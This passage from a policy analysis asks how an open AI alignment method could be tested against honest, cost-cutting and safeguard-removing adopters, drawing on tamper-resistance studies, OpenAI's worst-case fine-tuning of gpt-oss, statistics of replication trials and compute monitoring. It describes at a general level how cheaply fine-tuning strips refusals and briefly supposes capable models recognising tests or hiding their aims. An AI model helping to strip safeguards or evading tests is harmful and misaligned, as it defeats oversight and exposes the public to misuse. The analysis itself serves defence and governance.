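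Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, take a more relaxed view. They classify accidental damage to safeguards as an accident risk and deliberate stripping as a misuse risk. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops models and so has an interest in the answer. Their position is still defensible for current models on the present evidence, but it is much harder to defend for a project whose models could do serious damage the first time that removing safeguards went wrong.

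### Habits are easier to change than gaps are to fill

Some safeguards are much harder to remove than others. Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests but leaves in place the knowledge needed to answer them. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes what fine-tuning adds as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little further training is often enough to undo the refusals, because the model doesn't have to learn the answers.

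Removing safeguards can uncover an answer that they block, but not one on a subject the model never learned. To get that answer, someone has to find good material on the subject and teach it to the model. The less the model has already learned about the subject, the more material this takes.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. In the strictest version of the filter, a program dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a second program to keep some of the harmless documents in the last stage of training. Even with the second program, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power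 that training required.

To avoid working with dangerous information, the researchers tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for it. In the harder version of the test, which did not list the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The filtering still hindered this after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments). Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning did not undo the filtering's effect either, so the same safeguard protected against both accidental and deliberate weakening.

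O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $100 at three dollars per chip-hour. Getting the material is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The biology documents came from a research project that spent over $200,000 on its documents and test questions, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore holds back people with computing power but no expertise more than it does a state weapons programme.

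Filtering also doesn't protect against someone who supplies the missing information with the request. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. Adding a safeguard after pre-training reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. An AI agent that can search the web may be able to find the missing information itself. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the information could find it without the model anyway, but a much more capable model might make better use of it than the person could.

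Filtering has a more basic limit for an alignment project, because it seems to work for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Models trained on text without toxic material have sometimes been easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. Accepting correction and telling the truth, which are meant to prevent loss of control, are also general tendencies. So filtering, the most durable safeguard so far, protects mainly against misuse, and researchers have nothing comparable to protect these tendencies.

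### How far removal can be made harder

In TamperBench's tests of refusals, each of the 21 models had at least one modification that raised its score, where higher is worse, above 0.74 while largely preserving its abilities. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Two larger models did no better in a smaller test, reaching 0.88 and 0.93.

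Five of the 21 models came with defences that other researchers had built to make safeguards harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues applied seven more defences themselves. Most made almost no difference. One of the five lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's score on the general knowledge test fell from about 45 to 18 per cent even before anyone attacked it. No adopter that had to compete would accept such a loss of performance.

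The defences did better against weaker attacks. With shorter training and only a small share of harmful data, one defence cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it carefully. Such a defence might stop a careless cost-cutter or someone with little skill and patience, but not someone determined to remove the safeguards. Removing safeguards well also takes skill. When the researchers made one model as harmful as possible, ignoring the loss of ability, its score on the knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model damaged that badly may be of little use in an attack, even if it no longer refuses to help.

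Developers are also unreliable judges of their own defences. They often claim that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when outsiders attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. The 10,000-step result for filtering comes from the filter's developers, who say that better attacks might succeed, so it needs outside testing too. The TamperBench comparison doesn't provide this, because it covered refusals, not missing knowledge.

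Experts agree that the removal of safeguards can be delayed but not prevented. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They see the realistic aim as making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Removal is already common. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

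The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including some from leading AI companies. It describes careful filtering of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". It adds that nobody can rely on prevention alone once a model's weights are public, and therefore calls for more research on helping society withstand misuse.

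No current model could pass a standard that required safeguards to be impossible to remove, so a realistic standard would have to set a minimum effort for removing them. That effort may be considerable for a frontier model. According to Tse and colleagues, the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune and run, so the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they point out that a single modified copy can spread to many users. The minimum effort therefore has to be high enough to deter the most capable person who might remove the safeguards and share the result, not the average user.

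### What carries over to a published method

Almost all these results concern finished models, but opening the project might also let adopters train their own models with its published method. The 10,000 steps, for example, measure how well a filtered model would hold up after release or theft, but an adopter that pre-trains its own model can skip the filter.

For honest adopters, filtering could still be a valuable part of a published method. It takes little computing power, so cost-cutters would have little reason to skip it, and it would protect any stolen copies. But it is hard to do well. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering one OpenAI model's training data proved ineffective, and they suggest that success may depend on how the filtering is implemented. Errors may become visible only at the end of a long training run, and the team might then have to start again. Filtering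 may also be unsuitable where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap heavily, as in computer security. A health laboratory could probably accept a model that knows little about dangerous pathogens, but a company that sells cyber defences needs one that knows something about attacks.

The results on accidental damage carry over more directly, because any adopter that fine-tunes its own model could run into the same problem. The remedy is harder to specify, because the last safe point to stop training varies. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, it ranged from step 8 to step 36 of a 40-step training run. For one model it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in another, although only the random starting conditions differed. A published method therefore couldn't just give a fixed stopping point. It would have to include tests for misalignment throughout training, and a team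 that couldn't run those tests would have to guess when to stop.

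## What each assumption demands as proof

Suppose the international project publishes its alignment method, including tests for misalignment at every stage of training, and asks governments to let others use it. The proof governments should ask for depends on which adopters they have in mind.

In the earlier notation, a team *a* applies the method M and gets a system M(*a*), which must pass a set of tests T. For honest adopters, the unknown is the failure rate, meaning the probability that M(*a*) fails if governments pick a team at random. They can estimate this by sampling teams, and a single failure only changes the estimate. Cost-cutters also have a failure rate, but it rises with what they can gain by skipping steps, so examiners have to offer them a real gain to measure it. For removers, the claim is that no modification R below a certain cost makes the system fail. One such modification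 is enough to refute this claim, which even a thousand failed attacks would not prove.

### A written method in other people's hands

Chemists use inter-laboratory studies to find out whether a written method gives the same result when different laboratories use it. The organisers send identical samples to several laboratories, which follow the same instructions, and compare the results. The usual guide is ISO 5725, an international standard in several parts. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021) reproduces the 2019 text of the part on running such a study. The foreword to the current edition, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), lists only minor corrections.

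Most of the procedure's rules about people would suit an alignment trial. The people who take the measurements should be typical of those who do so in routine work. The organisers should not normally explain anything beyond the written method, because they want to know what ordinary users can achieve from the text alone. Users should point out unclear instructions and report mistakes rather than quietly adjust their results. A supervisor in each laboratory oversees the work but must not take part in it. A panel of experts, including a statistician, plans the study and decides what to do about the results.

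For alignment, the panel could choose teams at random from everyone who wants to build advanced AI after opening, excluding the project's former scientists. Teams could practise on a small model first, as the ISO procedure lets laboratories do with spare material. If a team needed help, the project would have to revise the published text for everyone, and the count of successes would start again. The project should not judge the trial, since its staff may want credit for a success or prefer to keep their monopoly.

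*Protocol for the Design, Conduct and Interpretation of Method-Performance Studies* (Horwitz, 1995) sets a minimum of eight laboratories, or five if the work needs very expensive equipment. If few laboratories have the equipment, the study may include all of them. Including every developer might be possible for frontier AI if only about 30 actors could train a leading model, as Heim estimated. Laboratories that adopt the method later should show that they can perform as well as the original participants. An opening treaty could require the same of each new adopter.

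Before an inter-laboratory study, a method's developers often run a ruggedness test, in which they deliberately vary the conditions to see which ones matter. *Ruggedness Testing*, from the American standards organisation ASTM, gives temperature, pressure and humidity as examples, and recommends using a single laboratory so that the effects are easy to see. Horwitz wants the method's description to include the permissible range of each condition. CIPAC, an international body for pesticide analysis, recommends a procedure by the statistician W. J. Youden for these tests.

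Youden's design tests seven conditions, each with two settings, in eight runs instead of the 128 needed to test every combination. Each setting is used in four runs, and the difference between the two average results estimates the condition's effect. The design works well only if the conditions don't interact much. For an alignment method, the conditions might include the amount of safety data, the source of the practice tasks, the type of chip, the point at which training stops and the number of staff who review flagged tasks. The stopping point would need repeated runs because the last safe step varies so much by chance.

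### Variation, bad results and the examiners' own errors

Under the ISO procedure, each laboratory repeats its measurement, so that the statistician can separate two kinds of variation. If s_r is the typical spread between repeated results in one laboratory and s_L is the spread between laboratories, the overall spread s_R follows from

s_R² = s_L² + s_r².

Suppose each team trains a model several times and examiners measure its rate of harmful answers. If the standard deviation within teams (s_r) is 1 percentage point and the standard deviation between teams (s_L) is 3, the combined standard deviation (s_R) is about 3.2. Horwitz multiplies s_R by 2.8 to get the largest difference normally expected between two laboratories, which here is about 9 points. When results vary much more between teams than within them, the written method has probably left out something important.

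These formulas need a score on a continuous scale. The general principles part of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994) expressly limits the standard to such measurements. If a rare act of sabotage counts as failure, averages can hide it, so the panel has to count failures instead.

Treating bad results as chemists do would also be dangerous in an alignment trial. Horwitz excludes data spoiled by equipment faults or departures from the method, and lets statisticians remove up to two laboratories in nine as outliers. These rules make sense for measuring the fat in cheese, but in an alignment trial the outlier may be the team that built the dangerous system, and a spoiled run may be the honest error that governments want to know about. Teams that drop out should therefore count as failures unless the panel finds an unrelated cause.

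The examiners need testing too. Chemists test a method by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and checking how much the method recovers. The panel could similarly mix deliberately misaligned models in with the teams' models, without telling the examiners which they were. If the examiners caught only half of the planted models, they might also be missing half of the teams' failures.

### What thirty clean results prove

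If each team has an independent probability p of failing, the chance that n teams all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask which failure rates would make such a clean result very unlikely. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate they cannot exclude satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 30 clean results, the upper limit on the failure rate is nearly 10 per cent, and about 300 are needed to lower it to 1 per cent. The table also shows what those rates would mean for 50 independent adopters.

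| Teams, all successful | Highest failure rate not excluded | Chance that at least one of 50 adopters fails at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The middle column gives an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. Still, governments would learn very little about rare failures from Horwitz's minimum of eight laboratories, though it is reasonable for measuring how much results vary. One failure among 30 teams would raise the limit to about 15 per cent. If the examiners detected only half of all failures, the true rate could be as high as about 19 per cent even with 30 clean results.

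The project must also report every trial. If the true failure rate is 10 per cent, a trial with 30 teams has only a 4 per cent chance of recording no failures. Someone who could run 20 such trials and publish only the best one would have about a 58 per cent chance of reporting no failures.

No one could afford 300 complete training runs at the frontier. However, the ISO procedure defines a "laboratory" as a combination of operator, equipment and test site, so one site can count as several laboratories if it has separate staff and equipment. Thirty organisations with ten teams each might therefore repeat the later, cheaper stages of training 300 times, starting from a model that the project supplies, while a few teams train from scratch. But the ten teams in each organisation would share its managers and habits, and the trial would provide little evidence about errors in the earlier stages.

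Chemists don't always insist on an inter-laboratory trial either. *Harmonized guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis* (2002) accepts that full validation is not always practical or necessary. A project could cite this to justify testing its method only in-house, but it would then have no evidence of how well the method would work for less capable teams.

### How the next adopter may differ

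The rule of three assumes that the teams' results are independent. ISO's 1994 text defines independent results as ones that no previous result on a similar object has influenced. Thirty teams that download the same training code may all succeed, or all fail, for the same reason. If they use three code libraries between them and success depends entirely on the library, the trial contains three observations rather than 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate among libraries rises from 9.5 to 63 per cent. Sharing code weakens the inference less if every later adopter has to use one of those same libraries, but a flaw the tests missed would then affect a large share of adopters at once.

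The choice of participants can mislead governments even when every result is genuine. Suppose 60 per cent of future adopters are strong teams that fail 2 per cent of the time, and the rest are weak teams that fail 20 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is 9.2 per cent, but a trial of 30 strong teams would have about a 55 per cent chance of producing no failures. Volunteers would probably be stronger than average, since a weak team risks embarrassment and has fewer staff to spare.

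A larger sample can't make up for a change in the systems. Horwitz wants a laboratory to check a new method at both ends of the concentration range in which chemists will use it. Examiners could similarly test an alignment method on models of several sizes, but they could not test it on a system more capable than any that exists. If such a system could recognise the tests or conceal its aims, 300 successes with weaker models would not bound its failure rate. Governments could limit the certificate to the range the trial covered and require a new trial above it. Opening would then permit adopters to build only up to a certain level, which is less than many of them would want.

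### A trial with something to gain

An ordinary replication rewards teams for following the method, so examiners who want to learn about cost-cutting would have to reward something else as well. They could give each team a fixed computing budget and a deadline it can only just meet, and offer a large prize for the most useful model. The rules would require the alignment method, but only occasional inspections would enforce it, as might happen after opening. Teams would see some of their rivals' progress, since the racing model and the race experiment both suggest that this affects how much risk they take.

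Some teams should work without the prize, for comparison. Suppose the panel randomly assigns 20 teams to each condition and then examines complete records of their training runs. If six teams with the prize and one without it shortened the safety work, the rates would be 30 and 5 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 9 per cent of the time, so a trial of this size could detect only a strong temptation to shorten the safety work.

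The panel could also vary the prize to find how large it must be before teams start to drop the method. If nearly all of them keep it when the prize is $1 million but half abandon it at $10 million, governments can compare those sums with what an adopter would gain. A company that could beat its rival to market by skipping the last month of testing might gain hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments could then predict from the trial that many companies would skip it unless penalties or inspections deterred them.

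I expect such a trial to miss much real cost-cutting. No prize the panel could afford would motivate teams as strongly as the fear of bankruptcy, or of a hostile army with better weapons. Teams that know researchers are watching may behave better than usual. Some shortcuts develop over years, as managers get used to small omissions that have caused no harm. For safety, the panel would also have to use models well below the capability level at issue, and both the cost of the method and the reward for skipping it may be different for those models.

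Most of these errors make the method look more sustainable than it is. A trial in which teams cut corners would therefore be fairly good evidence against the method, while one in which they didn't would be weaker evidence for it. A trial could also make the method look less sustainable than it is, because teams may treat the contest as a game and take risks they wouldn't take with their own company's reputation.

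### Searching for the worst case

Testing a sample of adopters doesn't work when they are trying to remove safeguards, because one who succeeds can share the result with everyone who failed. Tse and colleagues therefore assess an open-weight model by the most a capable attacker could get out of it, rather than by its behaviour on release.

No safeguard withstands unlimited effort, so a testable claim needs limits. A complete claim would specify the attacker's budget, skill, time, and access to data and starting materials, as well as the harmful ability the attacker must not obtain. Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on tools that others have made. Skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the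 original developer's. A claim that covers only ordinary users is worth little unless something stops the higher tiers from sharing their tools.

A search can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what the examiners found. Tse and colleagues say simulated tampering provides tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could do, which seems too generous, since a better attacker might always do more. Governments could allow for this with a margin. To support a claim about attackers with $1 million, they might give several independent teams $10 million each and pay a large bonus for success. They should also give the teams full access to the weights, because an attacker would have it. Even then, the margin could be too small, because a team with ten times the money isn't ten times as ingenious.

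Such a claim also holds only for a limited time. If the cost of an attack halved every year, the tenfold margin would disappear in about 3.3 years, and an unexpected technique could remove it suddenly. Better tools can have the same effect without any change to the model, for example when attackers can connect it to a search engine or to other AI systems. Tse and colleagues would have developers test again after a material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. These are mostly changes the developer makes, so an opening treaty would also need tests at fixed intervals, because attackers improve even when the developer changes nothing.

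If a model fails a retest after its weights are public, governments can withdraw its certificate but can't recall the copies. Before the weights are released, they would therefore have to judge how expensive removing the safeguards will be for as long as the model remains dangerous, not only on the day of the test.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI ran a search of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues asked how dangerous the larger model could become if someone trained it for harm (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of earlier models had often reported only how reliably the released version refused unsafe requests.

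Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system to train one copy of the model to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level of that ability and further training was unlikely to change that.

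The modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. In biology, further training improved many scores, but the model remained below the expert baseline at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. Every model, including o3, scored zero on simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints.

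OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Existing open models matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI released it partly because of this evidence.

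So the case for release depended on the model's limited capabilities rather than on safeguards that withstood attack. An exclusive project could hardly make this argument about a system far more capable than any outside the project. Nor could it point to comparable open models, because exclusivity is supposed to prevent them. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. They also warn that a series of releases could raise the total danger considerably even if each adds only a little.

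The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. The training data was small and incomplete, the surrounding tools were simple, and there was no further pre-training, so a better attacker might have achieved more. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The researchers did not train the rival open models for harm, which probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was compared with them.

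METR (2025), which externally reviewed the methodology, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR counted eight as implemented and a ninth as partly addressed. The unresolved request was for clear criteria for placing a model at the High level. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance for biology and chemistry, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. Readers therefore can't check how close the modified model came to failing.

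The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days with obtainable data, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The threat model excluded some better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request.

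For a decision about opening, I think governments should want the pass mark to be public before the attack begins, and reviewers to be free to publish without the project's permission. OpenAI's arrangement was better than no review, but the company chose the attacker, the threshold and the scope, and then judged the result.

### Stating each claim as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Operators of railways and nuclear plants have used safety cases for decades. The argument starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and connects each to evidence and assumptions that reviewers can challenge.

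For honest adopters, the main claim might be that a team following version 3 of the method, with at least a specified staff and budget, has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing a system with a specified dangerous fault. The project would need to argue that the tests detect the fault, that the trial had enough independent teams, and that future adopters resemble those teams. Reviewers would probably focus on whether future adopters resemble the trial teams, because a trial that finds no fault gives no direct evidence of this.

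A safety case that covers cost-cutting adopters would also need a claim about their behaviour, such as that at least 95 per cent of them will complete the safety work when skipping it would gain them no more than $20 million. The evidence would come from incentive trials, measurements of alignment cost, and records of what companies have done under pressure. The case must also link the prize offered in the trials to what adopters would really gain by skipping the work. If penalties are supposed to keep that gain below $20 million, the case must include evidence that governments will enforce them.

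The claim about removers could be that nobody with less than $1 million and six months can restore a named ability in this model before January 2030. This is more precise than calling the model tamper-resistant, so it is easier to challenge. Reviewers can ask why the figure is $1 million, whether several groups could combine their work, and whether the evidence allows for better techniques before 2030. Miotti's suggested criterion, a minimum cost for jailbreaking a model, is a simpler claim of this kind that sets a budget but no date.

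A safety case can instead rest on a model's lack of capability. OpenAI's evidence would support the claim that gpt-oss gives an attacker of the specified kind little additional help, even if the attacker removes every refusal. This argument should stay separate from one based on safeguards, because it fails once the model becomes capable enough, however well its safeguards work.

A safety case doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a recent safety case. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the case had largely treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe. An alignment project with years of successful results could easily make the same assumption, so governments should pay a separate team to argue that the case is wrong.

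| Adopters covered | Test | Pass mark | What a failure shows | How long a result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Randomly chosen teams follow the published method without extra help | No failures among enough independent teams: about 30 for a 10% limit, 300 for 1% | The text is unclear, the team lacks something essential, or the method is fragile; the estimated failure rate rises | Until the method, the type of adopter or the capability of the systems changes |
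| Cost-cutting | Teams compete for a real reward under tight budgets and deadlines | An agreed share of teams completes the safety work at a stated level of reward | The method costs too much for that level of competition, or inspections and penalties are too weak | Until rewards, computing costs, rivalry or enforcement change |
| Removers | Independent experts with full access to the weights search for the most damaging modification | No success within a stated budget, skill level and time, with a margin for better attackers | The claim is false at that level of effort, however many other attacks failed | Until attacks become cheaper or better, possibly within months; public weights stay public afterwards |

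## Whether monitoring, enforcement and public defences can cover the rest

Governments that accept a safety case that does not cover removers would have to rely on inspectors, chip makers, courts and the owners of likely targets for protection from them. The most detailed plans concern computing power, and they would work much better against cost-cutters than removers.

### What counting operations can catch

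The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits how many arithmetic operations anyone may use for training. Developers can train with fewer than 10^22 operations without permission, but larger runs need approval and must be open to monitoring by inspectors. The draft bans post-training (further training of a finished model, including fine-tuning) above 10^23 operations, and all training above 10^24. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in a declared facility under supervision. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

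Scher and colleagues chose these limits to stop anyone from building superintelligence, not to protect safeguards. To see what the limits would do about removers, we can compare them with the size of a typical modification. A standard estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on one million tokens therefore takes about

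6 × 7×10^10 × 10^6 = 4.2×10^17 operations.

This is about 1/24,000 of the monitoring threshold. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed could do this much arithmetic in about a minute.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with the 10^22 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 70 billion weights on 1 million tokens | 4.2×10^17 | 24,000 times below |
| Fine-tuning 1 trillion weights on 1 million tokens | 6×10^18 | 1,700 times below |
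| O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack on a filtered model | 1.2×10^19 | 800 times below |
| Sixteen H100s training for a year | 5×10^23 | 50 times above |
| OpenAI's original training of the larger gpt-oss model | 5×10^24 | 500 times above |

Inspectors could therefore examine a cost-cutter's large training runs, but they would not see the small modifications that remove refusals. Lowering the compute threshold enough to catch these would be unworkable, because a single H100 can perform 4.2×10^17 operations in about 15 minutes.

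The threshold suggests that tamper resistance should aim to make removing a safeguard take more than 10^22 operations, so that removers would have to use runs large enough for inspectors to monitor. For a model with 70 billion weights, 10^22 operations is enough to fine-tune on about 24 billion tokens. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of 10^24 operations at around a million dollars, so 10^22 would cost roughly $10,000. Data filtering still hindered tampering after 1.2×10^19 operations in tests by O'Brien's group, but nobody has shown that it would withstand 800 times as many.

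Even a safeguard that met this target would not be secure. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 operations in about a week, and MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters of that size. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a data centre with 10,000 chips but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. Someone removing the safeguard could also divide the work into several smaller runs, unless the treaty counted successive runs on the same model together.

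The thresholds would also become less effective over time. The number of operations needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. If this continued for five years, a run of 10^22 operations would achieve what takes about 2.4×10^24 today. The MIRI draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient, to prevent this. Publishing the alignment method could undermine those restrictions if the method contained such improvements.

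### What inspectors would look for in a large run

Under the draft, a developer planning a run above 10^22 operations must first report all its training code, all its data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing. During training, the treaty's technical body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and pause the run if it finds worrying behaviour. Inspectors can also use cameras and power measurements, or repeat some of the declared work to confirm that the chips did it.

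These checks would catch a developer who used a forbidden technique. But a developer cutting costs leaves out a required step, so inspectors would also need a list of those steps. Counting operations wouldn't reveal the omission, because safety training can use so few. In Huang's experiments, it took at most 15 minutes on eight chips, or about 7×10^18 operations if the chips ran at full speed. That is less than a thousandth of the monitoring threshold, and a much smaller share of a frontier training run.

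The inspectors would therefore have to read the records to check that the safety examples were in the training data in the right amounts and that the practice tasks didn't reward cheating. They would also check whether the team tested for misalignment at each stage, what it did about bad results, and whether it completed the final month of testing. Reading the records would be a lot of work, as reviewing flagged practice tasks was for Anthropic's staff.

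Inspectors would also need to know that the model in use is the one they examined. They could record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of them. They could then detect later fine-tuning by comparing fingerprints, even if nobody had noticed it happening. This would work only in data centres that inspectors can enter. Adopters would have to register every legitimate update, and inspectors would have to retest the model after each one.

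After opening, governments would have to monitor how adopters use models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder. Large training runs need fast connections between chips, so inspectors can prevent these runs by allowing only slow connections. But slow connections would not stop someone from fine-tuning a model on a single server or using a finished model to plan an attack.

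In the published version of the proposal, Scher and colleagues write that once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use too, and that this would be more invasive. Their treaty tries to stop development before anyone has such a model. An exclusive project might already have one when it opens up, so governments would need more than the monitoring system they had used to enforce the monopoly.

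### Keeping the weights out of removers' hands

If inspectors can't detect fine-tuning, governments can try to keep the weights from people who would remove the safeguards. The simplest way is to keep the model on the project's own computers and let adopters use it remotely. The project can then look for misuse across an account's whole history, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a notable potential advantage of closed models in *AI safety is not a model property*. An analyst who reviews hundreds of requests, perhaps after an attack, has far more evidence than a model that processes one request at a time.

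Remote access does not protect a model's safeguards if the project also lets customers fine-tune the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise the safety training of one of the company's closed models. The attack took ten examples and cost less than $0.20. A project that offered such a service would have to test each customised model before the customer could use it.

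Some states will insist on running the model on their own chips. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, might let them do so while preventing them from reading or copying the weights. But most enclaves are in general-purpose processors, which are too slow for large models. Gomes cites a test with DeepSeek models in which specialised AI chips were on average 12 times faster. According to another study he cites, data currently travels unprotected between the two kinds of chip. He concludes that enclaves can protect small models now, but not yet frontier ones.

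Chip makers could instead build the controls into the AI chips. Attestation means that a chip produces signed evidence of what it is running. One proposal, FlexHEG, would put each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces agreed rules. Gomes would begin with three rules:

- chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size;
- the most capable models run only on attested chips, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies;
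- chips regularly confirm that they comply, and lose some of their capability if they don't.

Removing safeguards takes negligible computing power, as Gomes himself emphasises, so the record of training runs would miss most people who do it, just as MIRI's monitoring threshold would. The restriction on copying is more promising because it would stop them from moving the weights to an unsupervised machine. The same hardware could in principle also block any unapproved change to the weights.

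None of these measures is ready. Scher and colleagues say remote attestation is at an early stage and that a chip's owner could avoid it by not installing an update. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that would hold up against a state that fears getting caught. Governments would then need time to replace or refit existing chips. Smuggling also makes chips harder to control. Gomes reports that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

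An exclusive project could make the transition easier. AI chips typically last only a few years, so if the monopoly lasted a decade and every new chip had these controls, few chips without them would still be in use when it ended. Governments could then supply the model only to adopters that ran it on attested hardware. This would not help with a model whose weights had already leaked. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models that developers have openly released, and their draft aims only to prevent large modifications.

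### Licences and penalties

Gomes describes chips with operating licences that the owner must renew periodically. If a licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. The chip can check its licence offline, so a military laboratory could use it without a permanent internet connection. An authority could refuse to renew the licence of an adopter that skipped its safety work. This is a serious threat to a company that needs its chips every day, but not to someone who needs only an hour on a borrowed server to fine-tune a stolen model.

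Fines have a similar limitation, because a company that cares only about money will obey only if the fine, multiplied by its chance of getting caught, exceeds what it would gain by breaking the rule. The European Union's AI Act has transparency rules with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If the same maximum applied to skipped safety work, a company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of €1.5 billion. With a one in ten chance of getting caught, it would expect to lose €150 million, enough to deter a shortcut worth €100 million but not one worth €200 million. At the same odds, a start-up with no sales would expect to lose only €1.5 million.

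Authorities could catch more commercial adopters by testing their products. An examiner can buy a subscription to a public service and check whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Nobody can test a private model this way, so the method is least useful against a small group that keeps its modified copy secret.

### Who answers for a modified model in Europe

The AI Act is the most developed example of legal duties for people who modify models. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, apply mainly to the models' "providers". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Most fine-tuning is therefore exempt from these duties.

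Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the person modifying the model doesn't know how much computing power was used to train the original, and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of a fixed amount. For models that pose a systemic risk, that amount is 10^25 operations, so the limit is about 3.3×10^24. The fine-tuning run on one million tokens would be about 8 million times smaller. Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot", because the most dangerous modifications take the least computing power.

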